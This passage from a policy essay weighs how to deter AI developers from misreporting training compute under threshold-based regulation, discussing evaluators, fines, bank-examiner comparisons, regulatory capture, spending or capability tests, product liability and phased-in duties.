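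An evaluator with an employee's access could see which jobs ran on the cluster and what utilization engineers measured. If this access raised the chance of suspicion for a slight understatement from 5% to 50% and the chance of evidence from 70% to 90%, p would increase from about 1% to 13.5%, with the chance of proof still at 30%. The expected sanction from a €300 million fine would then be about €40 million, enough to deter a gain of €20 million, though a €30 million fine would still be too small.

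These numbers hold only if the evaluator checks compute and reports the result to the authority. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes Amodei's plan, in which evaluators would check that safety practices work as described. A law would have to require them to check the compute total too. It would also have to place evaluators in companies that claim to be below the threshold, because a company that underreported its compute to get below it would otherwise have no evaluator.

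Critics doubt that evaluators without legal powers would achieve much. Amodei's September essay compared them to bank examiners, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report on CNBC's coverage, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming. Hill says bank regulators can stop a line of business, limit growth or force out managers, while the proposed evaluators could only investigate and report.

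This objection is stronger for unsafe models than for false compute figures. An evaluator doesn't need to stop a training run to expose a false total, as long as a regulator receives the evidence and can impose a penalty. Amodei's November proposal also addresses part of the objection, since it would let the government block releases and training runs.

Examiners' closeness to the company is a more serious problem. Bank examiners can become too sympathetic to the banks they supervise, and the US Government Accountability Office has warned that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation doesn't require the managers of its supervision teams to rotate (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Political support for close supervision can also fade. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, announced in September that it would limit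 the number of days examiners spend at banks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that the strength of mandatory testing is limited by the testing agency's capacity.

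David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance costs are fixed, so a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb them but makers of many small custom models cannot. Hill makes a similar point about bank supervision.

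The arithmetic supports Sacks, since an evaluation team that costs €5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with €10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one with €50 million. But a law can require evaluators only at developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as California and New York do with their heaviest duties. Few small custom models come near 10^26 operations on their own. The objection becomes much stronger if a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the compute used to train the original, because many ordinary businesses could then cross the compute threshold. The objection also applies to the EU, where the duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue test.

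### The case for making less depend on compute

Heavy penalties can do harm when the measure of compute is imprecise. Two providers with identical models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one classed its discarded synthetic text as failed experiments and the other as rejected samples. A €300 million fine would then penalize a provider for a bookkeeping choice that didn't affect safety. Large providers can pay lawyers to defend such choices, but a small one may pay the fine or avoid the market.

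Fear of penalties also makes people less candid. In US aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential NASA-run system within ten days, because the authorities value learning about the mistake more than punishing it. An AI company has no equivalent protection when one of its engineers finds an error in last year's compute total.

The law could also attach duties to companies rather than to individual training runs. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed choosing which developers to cover by features such as their annual spending on AI research and development. A covered company would owe the same duties whatever the size of a particular training run, so G would be close to zero for a false compute figure, and even a small chance of a small fine would deter misreporting. Companies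 could misstate their spending instead, but auditors and tax authorities already check it. However, a spending test could miss a start-up that trains one dangerous model cheaply, and could cover a large company whose models are harmless.

Capability tests, already an alternative to compute in the EU, measure what legislators care about more directly than compute does. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute limits for pacing frontier AI development, because they reward developers for making models safer. But developers can manipulate test results as well as compute totals. They can test a model without its best tools or prompts, or stop testing before it succeeds. Capability tests also can't be run until a model exists, whereas compute can be estimated beforehand.

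*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December, hold makers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products, including software. Makers can't escape this liability by reporting less compute. But liability only arises after somebody has been hurt, and a company can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. Liability can add to the losses of a developer that hid a dangerous model, but it doesn't alert the authorities to the model's existence.

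A legislature could also keep compute as the test but phase duties in gradually instead of imposing them all at one threshold. If duties that cost €10 million a year all begin at 10^25 FLOP, a provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^25 saves €20 million over two years. If the duties instead phased in evenly between 0.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, the same false report would save about €2.7 million. A 1% chance of a €300 million fine, which is an expected sanction of €3 million, would then be just enough to deter it. Lawmakers would have to write several levels of duties, and some smaller providers would face light requirements for the first time.
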